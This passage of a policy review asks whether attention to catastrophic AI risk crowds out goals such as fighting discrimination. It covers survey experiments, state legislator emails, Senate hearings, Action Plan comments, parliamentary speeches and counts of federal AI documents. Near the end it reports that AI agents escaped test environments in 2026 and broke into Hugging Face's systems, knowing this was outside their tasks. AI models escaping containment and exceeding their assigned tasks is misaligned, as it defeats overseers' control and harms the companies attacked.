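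Public concern about one danger can also persist when another appears. Psychologists use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people worry less about some dangers as they worry more about another. Many campaigners feared that Covid-19 would push climate change out of people's minds. For *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about the climate had declined, and respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid-19.

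*Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found support for a limited pool of attention during the pandemic but not for a limited pool of worry. People may think and talk about a problem less for a while yet report just as much concern when asked. The study did not measure what governments did.

### What made displacement detectable

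Crowding out is easiest to measure when the total is fixed. A speech has limited room and the grant budget for 2006 was nearly flat, so a gain for one goal meant a loss for another. Before then, grants grew rapidly, which hid any such trade-off.

A shock with a known date helps to separate causes. The September 11 attacks did not cause the end of Project Impact, because the decision to end it came before them. Without a clear date for the shock, an observer in 2005 could easily have blamed the war on terrorism for the programme's end.

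Researchers also need a comparable earlier period, and the FEMA case shows that the choice of period can greatly affect the result. Jennings and colleagues were able to apply the same 19 topics to speeches from 1945 onwards, and Evensen and colleagues were able to return to the same people. Most critics compare FEMA after 2001 with FEMA under Witt, when natural disasters came first. But Birkland and Waterman themselves call that period an anomaly in a history dominated by civil defence. A comparison with the 1980s would show a much smaller loss, because natural disasters were already near the bottom of the agency's list then.

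## Experiments on citizens and legislators

The history of disaster policy leaves some doubt about what the US government would have done without the 2001 attacks. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who reads about a priority. The people who don't read about it show how much the others would have cared about rival goals anyway, which is *A*₀ in the notation used earlier. But researchers can control what a citizen reads far more easily than what a legislature does.

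### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran Study 1 with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 with 4,800 Americans in June.

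In each study, one group saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group saw headlines about present harms such as bias, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their 69 hypotheses in advance.

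For each kind of risk, participants rated "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. That question combines two ideas, so from Study 2 onwards Hoes and Gilardi also asked about likelihood (whether the problem would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did).

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are P-values adjusted for the number of tests, because testing dozens of hypotheses produces some striking results by chance. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its P-value is below 0.05.

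| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: capability, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Existential risk: capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Present harms: capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Present harms: capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Present harms: likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
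| Present harms: impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people believe more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In Study 1, the headlines increased that concern, which is consistent with alarm about one harm spreading to others. The increase was smaller in Study 3 and no longer significant after the adjustment.

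Only one result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The unadjusted result was clearly significant, but the adjusted one narrowly missed the usual threshold. These people also rated present harms as somewhat more likely, so their overall concern may hardly have changed.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply that the true effect on impact was between −0.18 and +0.40, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce. Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement about each kind of risk, whereas Study 2 asked them to rate only one. Study 3 would therefore have missed a distraction effect confined to Britain. Hoes and Gilardi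 have put their data on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers could check for such an effect by splitting Study 2 by country.

The article's title is stronger than this evidence supports. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

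Hoes and Gilardi also measured outcomes closer to regulation. They asked how important people found other societal issues and whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development, and Study 2 added questions about support for AI policies. The article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact and gives no results for these questions in its main text, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to support audits of hiring software or less concerned about housing.

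*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that used longer texts. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms, with questions before and after. Afterwards, readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not appear to change, with odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of no change. They also did not appear to hold developers less responsible for AI's harms, although the odds there were only about 3 to 1. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that warnings about catastrophe lead people to blame companies less.

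This part of the study had no control group. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so the loss of confidence could partly reflect the change of questions.

### Emails to state legislators

Legislators matter more to the argument than survey participants do. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, ran an experiment on them in late 2021. With a non-partisan think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as one about competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. A control message gave only basic background on the think tank. Every legislator could also sign up for a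 webinar on AI.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. Messages about economic and geopolitical effects did no better than messages about social and ethical ones among Republicans or Democrats.

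This result counts against one version of the complaint about competitiveness, in which legislators find economic rivalry more interesting than discrimination. It is weaker evidence about crowding out, because each legislator received a single message with nothing competing against it. A legislator who clicked on a story about China might have been just as ready to click on one about Williams. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction, and neither frame was about catastrophe. Clicking takes little effort, and the 30 per cent gain is relative, so if 10 in every 100 legislators engaged with the control message, 13 would have engaged with a story.

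Schiff and Schiff also found that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, so an agreed priority would probably displace other goals most in states where the fewest people are available to work on AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to engage. Edelman's theory of symbolic satisfaction would predict this if passing one law makes legislators feel that they have dealt with the subject. But legislators who had already passed a law may instead have known more and needed a webinar less. Schiff and Schiff did not assign the laws at random, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

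### When one policy weakens support for another

Climate researchers have tested more directly whether one policy reduces support for another. Raimi (2021) reviews this work in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and concludes that such effects occur but are often small and avoidable.

Six of these experiments concerned a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the simplest version, participants imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax. The other half could also adopt a "nudge", a rule that signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. They could choose both.

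| Alternative on offer | Support for the tax without the alternative | Support for the tax with it |
|---|---|---|
| Green energy nudge, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Green energy nudge, repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Green energy nudge, tax described as costly | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge, tax described as costly, later experiment | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge, tax described as costly | 44% | 44% |

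Two of the four falls in support were significant on their own, and the six experiments together show a clear effect. In the last row, a nudge on pensions did not change support for the carbon tax. Crowding out therefore occurred only when the easy policy addressed the same problem as the hard one, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. People who considered the tax first supported the nudge just as much afterwards, so the effect ran in only one direction.

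People with policy experience were no less susceptible to this effect. In a survey of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, 76 per cent supported the tax when asked about it first, compared with 59 per cent when asked about the nudge first. In another experiment, the effect disappeared once participants learned that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions.

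If AI policy works the same way, a law on catastrophic risk should only slightly reduce support for bias audits among people who see catastrophe and bias as separate problems. It could reduce support more among people who see both laws as ways of "doing something about AI". A binding rule is more likely to lose support to a painless policy aimed at the same harm, such as a voluntary code that promises fair hiring software. That would weaken protection against discrimination even though no other goal had gained priority.

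Raimi also found that promoting a policy on environmental grounds sometimes raised support for further environmental measures, whereas promoting it as a way to save money did not, and sometimes lowered support. The competitiveness frame is loosely similar to the money-saving appeal. Lawmakers who promote an AI rule as good for business may win the vote on that rule without raising support for the next one.

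Other experiments found no crowding out, or the opposite. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) tested whether a technical fix for global warming would weaken support for cutting emissions. They described a method of reflecting sunlight back into space to about half of their 1,571 American participants. Support for a carbon tax was 68.7 per cent in that group and 65.5 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for people's views and backgrounds, they found a statistically significant increase of 3.5 percentage points. But they adjusted partly for beliefs about the tax that people reported after reading the description, which may itself have changed those beliefs. The unadjusted figures are more reliable, and they suggest that the description did little or no harm to support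 for the tax. A study of behaviour found much the same. When researchers tested climate messages on about 340,000 Facebook users, mentioning geoengineering mostly did not change people's willingness to support an environmental charity.

Most of these experiments use hypothetical policies, but *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* followed shoppers through a real one. People who became more favourable to the bag charge also became more favourable to charges on plastic bottles and excessive packaging, and the link was still there six months later. This is the opposite of crowding out, although people who were becoming more environmentally minded for some other reason would have shown the same pattern. The results may differ from those of the carbon tax experiments because people support further policies less when they think a new one has already solved the problem. People are unlikely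 to think a bag charge deals with bottles, but they may see a switch to green electricity as a solution to climate change.

### From opinion to committee time, budgets and drafting

A headline about extinction could push a rule on hiring software off the agenda by changing public opinion. This would require readers to care less about bias, stay that way for months, and let it affect what they tell pollsters or their representatives, who would then have to notice and act on it. Hoes and Gilardi tested only the first of these steps and found little sign that it happens.

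Crowding out can also happen without any change in what voters think. A company can lobby a minister, a committee chair can fill a witness list with security experts, or sponsors can trade away a clause to win votes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

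Officials can ignore public opinion more freely on AI than on many subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) urges campaigners to engage the public, arguing that democratic governments respond to it. But it also reports that people favour rules for AI but rank the subject low among their concerns. A politician who drops a bias rule is therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it, even if people say they are very worried about bias.

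Rating scales also don't make participants choose between concerns. A participant can rate both extinction and discrimination 8 out of 10. A committee chair who has six days for hearings and gives five to extinction has only one left for discrimination, even if he or she is equally worried about both. The pandemic research on climate change found a similar split between attention and worry.

Legislatures usually set budgets once a year, starting from the previous year's figures, so a week-long change in public opinion will barely affect them. A small number of staff and lawyers draft the laws and decide, for instance, whether a law covers every system used in hiring or only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Asking people how worried they are does not measure their views on that choice.

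The same gap would have weakened the opposite result. Even if the headlines had made people care much less about bias, the agencies that enforce Title VII would have had the same staff and legal duties immediately afterward.

### What an experiment on officials would need

A better experiment would make officials choose how to use a limited resource. A legislative research service could offer each state legislator one free piece of work in the coming session, such as a draft bill or a legal memo, on a topic the legislator chooses. Before the offer, some legislators would receive a briefing on catastrophic risk, some on discrimination, and some on a subject unrelated to AI. If fewer legislators asked for help with discrimination after the catastrophic risk briefing than after the unrelated one, the difference would be a direct estimate of crowding out. The list of topics should include housing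 and other matters outside AI, since prioritizing catastrophic risk might displace those instead.

The briefing should also vary whether people are told that the priority is agreed, because the theory concerns agreed priorities and Hoes and Gilardi varied only what people read about. Researchers could truthfully tell half of the catastrophe group that legislators from both parties had endorsed the goal. If requests for help with discrimination fell more in that half, that would show that agreement itself pushes other goals aside, beyond the effect of the subject matter.

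Researchers could send a briefing to randomly chosen legislators, then track the bills each legislator sponsors and the hearings that follow. The comparison would be harder to make than in an experiment on citizens, because legislators talk to each other and the briefing would soon reach others in the same chamber. The usual solution is to randomize whole chambers, but the United States has only 99 state legislative chambers. With that sample, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were larger than about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect to expect from a briefing.

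An allocation exercise would be cheaper. After reading one of the briefings, officials or committee staff would divide 100 staff hours among AI goals. Some would have a fixed total, and others could ask for more hours if they gave a reason. Comparing the two versions would give a rough value for *g*, the growth in capacity that a priority brings. Samples of a useful size are possible, since about 500 local elected officials in the United States answered researchers' questions about AI in 2022, and about 500 did so again in 2023. Because the hours would be imaginary, it would make sense to run the exercise with staff who are about to plan a real session and compare their answers with the calendar they then adopt.

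## Hearings, public comments and lawmakers' messages

Hearing transcripts, speeches and lawmakers' posts record what legislators discussed and whom they invited to speak, which the experiments leave out. But they can't show what would have happened if catastrophic risk had never become a priority. The closest substitute is a record from before it became one.

### Congress before the safety debate

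*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines how AI was framed in the United States. Schiff, who also co-ran the email experiment on state legislators, collected about 4.9 million public posts from Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. A post counted under a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count under several frames or none. The ethics frame covered subjects such as bias and human rights, the innovation frame covered growth and productivity, and the competition frame covered the contest with China.

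Schiff also tested whether the public led Congress. The last column of the table shows how far Congress's posts rose above their weekly average in weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual on the same subject. P-values are in brackets.

| Frame | Share of public posts | Share of Congress's posts | Rise in Congress's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 5% | 28% (413 posts) | 13% (0.149) |
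| Innovation | 19% | 28% (417 posts) | 20% (0.015) |
| Competition | 4% | 13% (187 posts) | 4% (0.733) |
| All posts on AI | 100% | 100% (1,477 posts) | 22% (0.003) |

Over the three years, the ethics frame went from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, and the competition frame from almost none to about a quarter. These shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent, as the shares of topics in a speech do, so growth in one frame did not automatically shrink another. If the contest with China was pushing ethics aside, the effect was too weak to stop ethics from rising steeply. But posts are quick to write, and Congress produced only six or seven a week about AI, so these figures are weak evidence of how committees spent their time.

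Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but had no special influence on ethics. A second model, which added *New York Times* coverage and data from the two preceding weeks, supported the same conclusion. The result for ethics is less clear than the conclusion suggests, because the estimate is positive and only somewhat smaller than the one for innovation. People who post with #AI are also an unusual public, since only about one in twenty of their posts touched on ethics.

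Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has become popular since. The data therefore can't test the distraction claim, but they show that ethics was already prominent in Congress when almost nobody there was talking about extinction.

### The Senate's oversight hearings

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement on extinction, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of six hearings called "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers all six, which contain 15 hours of testimony. Leach first recorded which interest each witness represented, then sorted passages of about three lines into themes to find ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

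The article describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Its text gives their number as 21 in one place and 16 in another, where it counts ten of them as industry representatives. The appendix lists 21 people:

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
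| Academia, without industry ties | 4 |
| News media and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

"Overwhelmingly" is too strong, since eight of 21 is 38 per cent and adding the three people with mixed affiliations gives only a bare majority. One of those three is Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. It is more telling that nobody on the list represented a trade union or a civil rights organisation.

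Leach found three shared understandings. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The second was that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen because companies were in a gold rush. The third was that AI is a contest between nations and their values. One chief executive warned against copying China's state-driven rules, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

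Leach argues that these ideas made present harms, such as discrimination and pollution, look acceptable in exchange for future benefits. This supports critics of the competitiveness frame much more than critics of safety. Fear of catastrophe came up in the hearings, but it isn't one of the three understandings, and Leach complains that Altman's and Blumenthal's fears did not make them willing to slow the technology down.

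Leach also argues that senators took up these ideas from industry, but the quotations do not show that industry voiced them first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Nvidia's William Dally, the industry witness Leach quotes using the same image, spoke at the third. Coons likewise raised Chinese values four hearings before the chief executive who warned against China's rules spoke.

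The method also limits the findings. Leach was the only coder, looked specifically for ideas that rested on technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, and did not count how often each appeared. Leach chose the hearings for their subject and had no comparison group, such as hearings on another technology or on AI before 2023, so it is hard to know whether senators were unusually deferential or talked as they usually do about a new industry.

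How the first hearing is read depends heavily on the coder. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the same session as part of a "fear-based" debate in which senators and witnesses proposed licences, audits and a new federal regulator. Both readings have a basis in the transcript, because Altman promised cures and asked for regulation on the same day.

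### Other goals in 2023

The subcommittee's choice of hearing topics counts against the simple view that warnings about extinction distracted lawmakers from other problems. While those warnings were prominent, it held two of its six hearings on present harms, one on AI and journalism and one on election deepfakes. Elsewhere in Congress, members introduced bipartisan bills on privacy technology, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes between July and September 2023. Few such bills become law, so they are better evidence of interest than of commitment.

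Public interest seems to have held up too. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news, than between ChatGPT's release and that spring. A simple regression on search data from January 2022 onwards, which controls for general interest in AI, links more searches about existential risk to slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics there was no clear effect. The regression is reliable only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, and a widely read article that covered both subjects would be enough to bias the results.

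The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Funding is harder to redirect than attention, and foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this one may reflect decisions from before the extinction debate. Still, it makes a sudden collapse in support unlikely.

### Ten thousand comments on the Action Plan

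In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and had a language model classify the rest. The model discarded 485 as unserious or too vague. That left 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a broad category that includes individuals, universities, charities, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

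Technology companies disagreed about openness and export controls, but nearly all wanted American leadership and few binding rules. Many also asked for preemption, a federal law barring states from making their own rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta warned that differing state laws would slow innovation. Anthropic was the main exception on safety, asking for mandatory tests if models were shown to pose serious national security risks. The companies rarely mentioned discrimination, but the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wrote about wrongful arrests and denied loans and asked for enforceable bias audits.

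Abiri sees the companies' comments as proof of how fully they have adopted the language of national security, which turns ordinary policy choices into questions of survival. That may be right, but the companies were answering a government that had just ordered the removal of "barriers to American leadership", and respondents tend to use the vocabulary of whoever asks the question. Altman urged senators to regulate AI in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The R Street Institute attributes part of this change to the new administration. A better test of displacement would compare these comments with what the same companies wrote in response to a request from the Biden administration. If they rarely mentioned discrimination then either, the focus on competitiveness did not displace it.

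The classification could also make crowding out look worse than it is. Carvão and colleagues asked the model to choose two "worldviews" per comment from a list of six. They told it to label comments that stressed American leadership "National Security Hawk", and to label them "Responsible AI Advocate" only if they clearly focused on fairness or ethics, not if they merely mentioned risk or accountability. If a company asked for both leadership and accountability, the coding could therefore leave out accountability. In an early comparison, two language models agreed on about 85 per cent of worldviews and about 99 per cent of respondent types.

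The filter removed some people with strong views, such as a respondent who called AI "a huckster scam". Another 463 comments stayed in the data without a valid second worldview. Many of these commenters considered training AI on creative work to be theft, and others feared for jobs or the environment. The White House published the plan that July under the title "Winning the Race", so the volume of comments from outside industry did not determine its title.

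### Jobs in 33 parliaments

Protecting livelihoods is the goal best documented internationally. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model's judgements of relevance matched a human coder's on 97.8 per cent of 538 test speeches, and on 85.8 per cent of 190 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

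Speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. The share of all speeches that concerned AI and work therefore tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent. Catastrophic risk and competitiveness became prominent over the same years, but neither stopped parliaments from discussing jobs.

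More talk about work did not mean more talk about protecting workers. Chueri and Törnberg sorted the policy responses in the speeches into four kinds:

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | limits on surveillance, a say for workers |
| Training | 20.6% | reskilling, AI literacy |
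| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, basic income |

Even the second row overstates the attention to working conditions, because more than a third of the regulatory content concerned copyright and the media. Only 13 per cent of that content, or about 3 per cent of all the responses, concerned software that manages workers, rules for platform work, or human oversight.

A frame can change how legislators pursue a goal without reducing how often they mention it. When a minister says that AI will create jobs if the country invests quickly enough, the speech counts as one about work, but the remedy, rapid investment, comes from the competitiveness frame. Among speeches that described AI as an opportunity for work, the largest topic was national competitiveness and innovation, at 37.8 per cent. Counting proposed remedies could detect this displacement, which a count of topics would miss.

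But party ideology explains much of the pattern. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described AI as a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of theirs. Most of these parties favoured business investment long before ChatGPT, so their enthusiasm for AI need not have displaced any plans to protect workers. Compensation may also be rare because parties have seen few people lose jobs to AI so far. The study starts in 2023 and did not code for catastrophic risk, so it cannot show whether that risk affected the choice of remedy.

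### From the race with China to rogue AI

In Congress, the main framing of AI has changed twice since 2023. The R Street Institute contrasts the Judiciary hearing of May 2023 with a Senate Commerce Committee hearing of 8 May 2025 entitled "Winning the AI Race". At the later hearing the chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry, and senators complained about European rules and the growing number of state laws. The author, who had testified at three hearings, concluded that the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress. Colorado's legislators had treated preventing algorithmic discrimination as a goal, but in this account state laws against it are obstacles to a national market, and so a reason for preemption.

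But the first hearing took place under a Democratic majority in a subcommittee on privacy and law, and the second under a Republican majority in the committee responsible for commerce. The commerce committee would probably have talked more about industry in 2023 as well.

In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) lists four witnesses, three from companies that sell AI or robots and one from the Brookings Institution. "Safety" at this hearing mostly meant what AI could do for patients and factories, so a keyword search for hearings on AI safety would wrongly include it.

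A month later, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met experts at a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Despite the title, they raised worries about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, and AI's energy use and effect on the climate. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, also quotes Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asking whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" in the AI race. At the time, Anthropic had just restricted access to a model because of its hacking ability. Alarm about that model did not stop other members from raising present harms, although members at a roundtable can each raise their own concerns without having to choose between them.

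In July 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September the Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to the International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that senators of both parties would hear from Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack. A week after the briefing's planned date, lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department for AI, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

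Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose job had included forecasting AI progress, testified on the matter before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand AIs had taken part in the attack and had known that it was outside their assigned tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028, and recommended moving computing power away from that work. The testimony also called for far more transparency, since the independent evaluator METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had spent just six days on site.

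The subcommittee handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its attention to rogue AI fits the prediction that an issue will move to a new venue when people come to see it differently. The time it spends on rogue AI could otherwise have gone to floods or hurricanes.

Competitiveness remains a concern. In an interview for PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), the Virginia Democrat argued that the United States could strengthen safeguards without losing its race with China. But loss of control now comes closest to an agreed priority in Congress. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Two House Democrats were preparing a bill with a similar emergency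 switch. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted constant oversight of the most capable models.

The same list included Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a public jobs programme for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a liability bill published by Representative Lori Trahan. None of the proposals that Hashim and Irwin describe is mainly about discrimination, whereas about half of Congress's AI posts in 2019 used the ethics frame. The comparison is rough, since it sets a newsletter's selection of bills against a count of posts, and Trahan's bill could help some victims of discrimination.

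Even if the decline is real, the Hugging Face attack did not start it. By May 2025 the race with China already dominated the debate, and some in Washington wanted to override state discrimination laws. The order of events rules out the most obvious cause, as it does for Project Impact, which ended before September 2001. The focus on competitiveness, the change of majority and the administration's open hostility to anti-bias policy remain possible causes. All three arrived at about the same time, so hearing records from 2025 can't separate their effects.

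The next Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, will be a better test. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their argument that AI's rapid growth demands action. If hearings on biased AI return while loss of control over AI stays at the top of the agenda, party control was probably the main reason they became scarce. If they don't return even under chairs who support them, there will be a much stronger case that safety is crowding them out.

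## Counting which risks laws and policy documents cover

Lawmakers can hold hearings on a problem for years without writing a rule about it, so researchers have started to count the laws, bills and strategies that cover each risk. The results depend heavily on which documents they collect and what they accept as covering a risk.

### How the largest count works

The largest count uses AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University maintains. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, screeners include a text only if it "directly and substantively" addresses AI. The Observatory tries to collect every such federal law, bill and regulation since 2020, every executive order, and the agency documents that attract the most interest. It collects state and foreign texts less systematically.

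AGORA's screeners split up large laws that deal with AI only in places, such as the annual defence authorisation act, and make each part that concerns AI a separate document. They leave out general laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but would include agency guidance on applying that act to racially biased AI.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, scored more than 950 of these documents against a list of 24 risks. They first gave six documents to five language models and six human reviewers, according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind the Observatory. They then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to read the whole collection. For each risk, the model gives a document one of three scores:

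| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | No mention of the risk |
| 2 (minimal) | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3 (good) | Explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more |

A document must address the risk itself to score above 1. For example, a bill that creates an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" (oversight that is inadequate or falls behind the technology) unless the bill describes how oversight might fail.

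The model seems to have had trouble with this rule. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, found that the model tended to credit documents with covering a risk when they merely used governance language. In a note on its *AI Governance Map*, the Initiative added that it could not rely on the high rank of "governance failure" because the model handled that category too poorly. The trial also covered only six documents, which can't contain many examples of all 24 risks, so the comparison with human reviewers is a weak test of the rarer categories. The team is still working on a systematic validation.

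### What 684 federal documents mention

In September 2026, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* applied these scores to 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It measured breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that come with detailed measures (a score of 3).

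| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Unreliable or incapable AI | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
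| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

The table leaves out "governance failure", which the model found in 267 documents, because of the doubts about that category.

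These figures do not fit the claim that catastrophic risk dominates AI policy. AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, appears in as many documents as environmental harm. Privacy and fraud come up more often than weapons. Security and reliability come up most often, and they are technical properties that almost any software buyer would want.

A weaker claim has more support. Federal documents mention weapons and dangerous capabilities somewhat more often than discrimination, and about three times as often as pollution or job quality. The goals that critics say are losing out do get little attention, but loss of control gets just as little.

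The size of catastrophic risk's lead over discrimination is uncertain because one document can count under several risks. The three categories closest to catastrophic risk have a total of 273 mentions, which could come from as few as 123 documents. Discrimination has a second category, for systems that work less well for some groups, with 84 mentions. Its two categories together could cover 87 to 171 documents. Catastrophic risk might therefore appear in three times as many documents as discrimination, or in fewer than discrimination does. Readers could work out the overlap from the scores for individual documents on the project's website.

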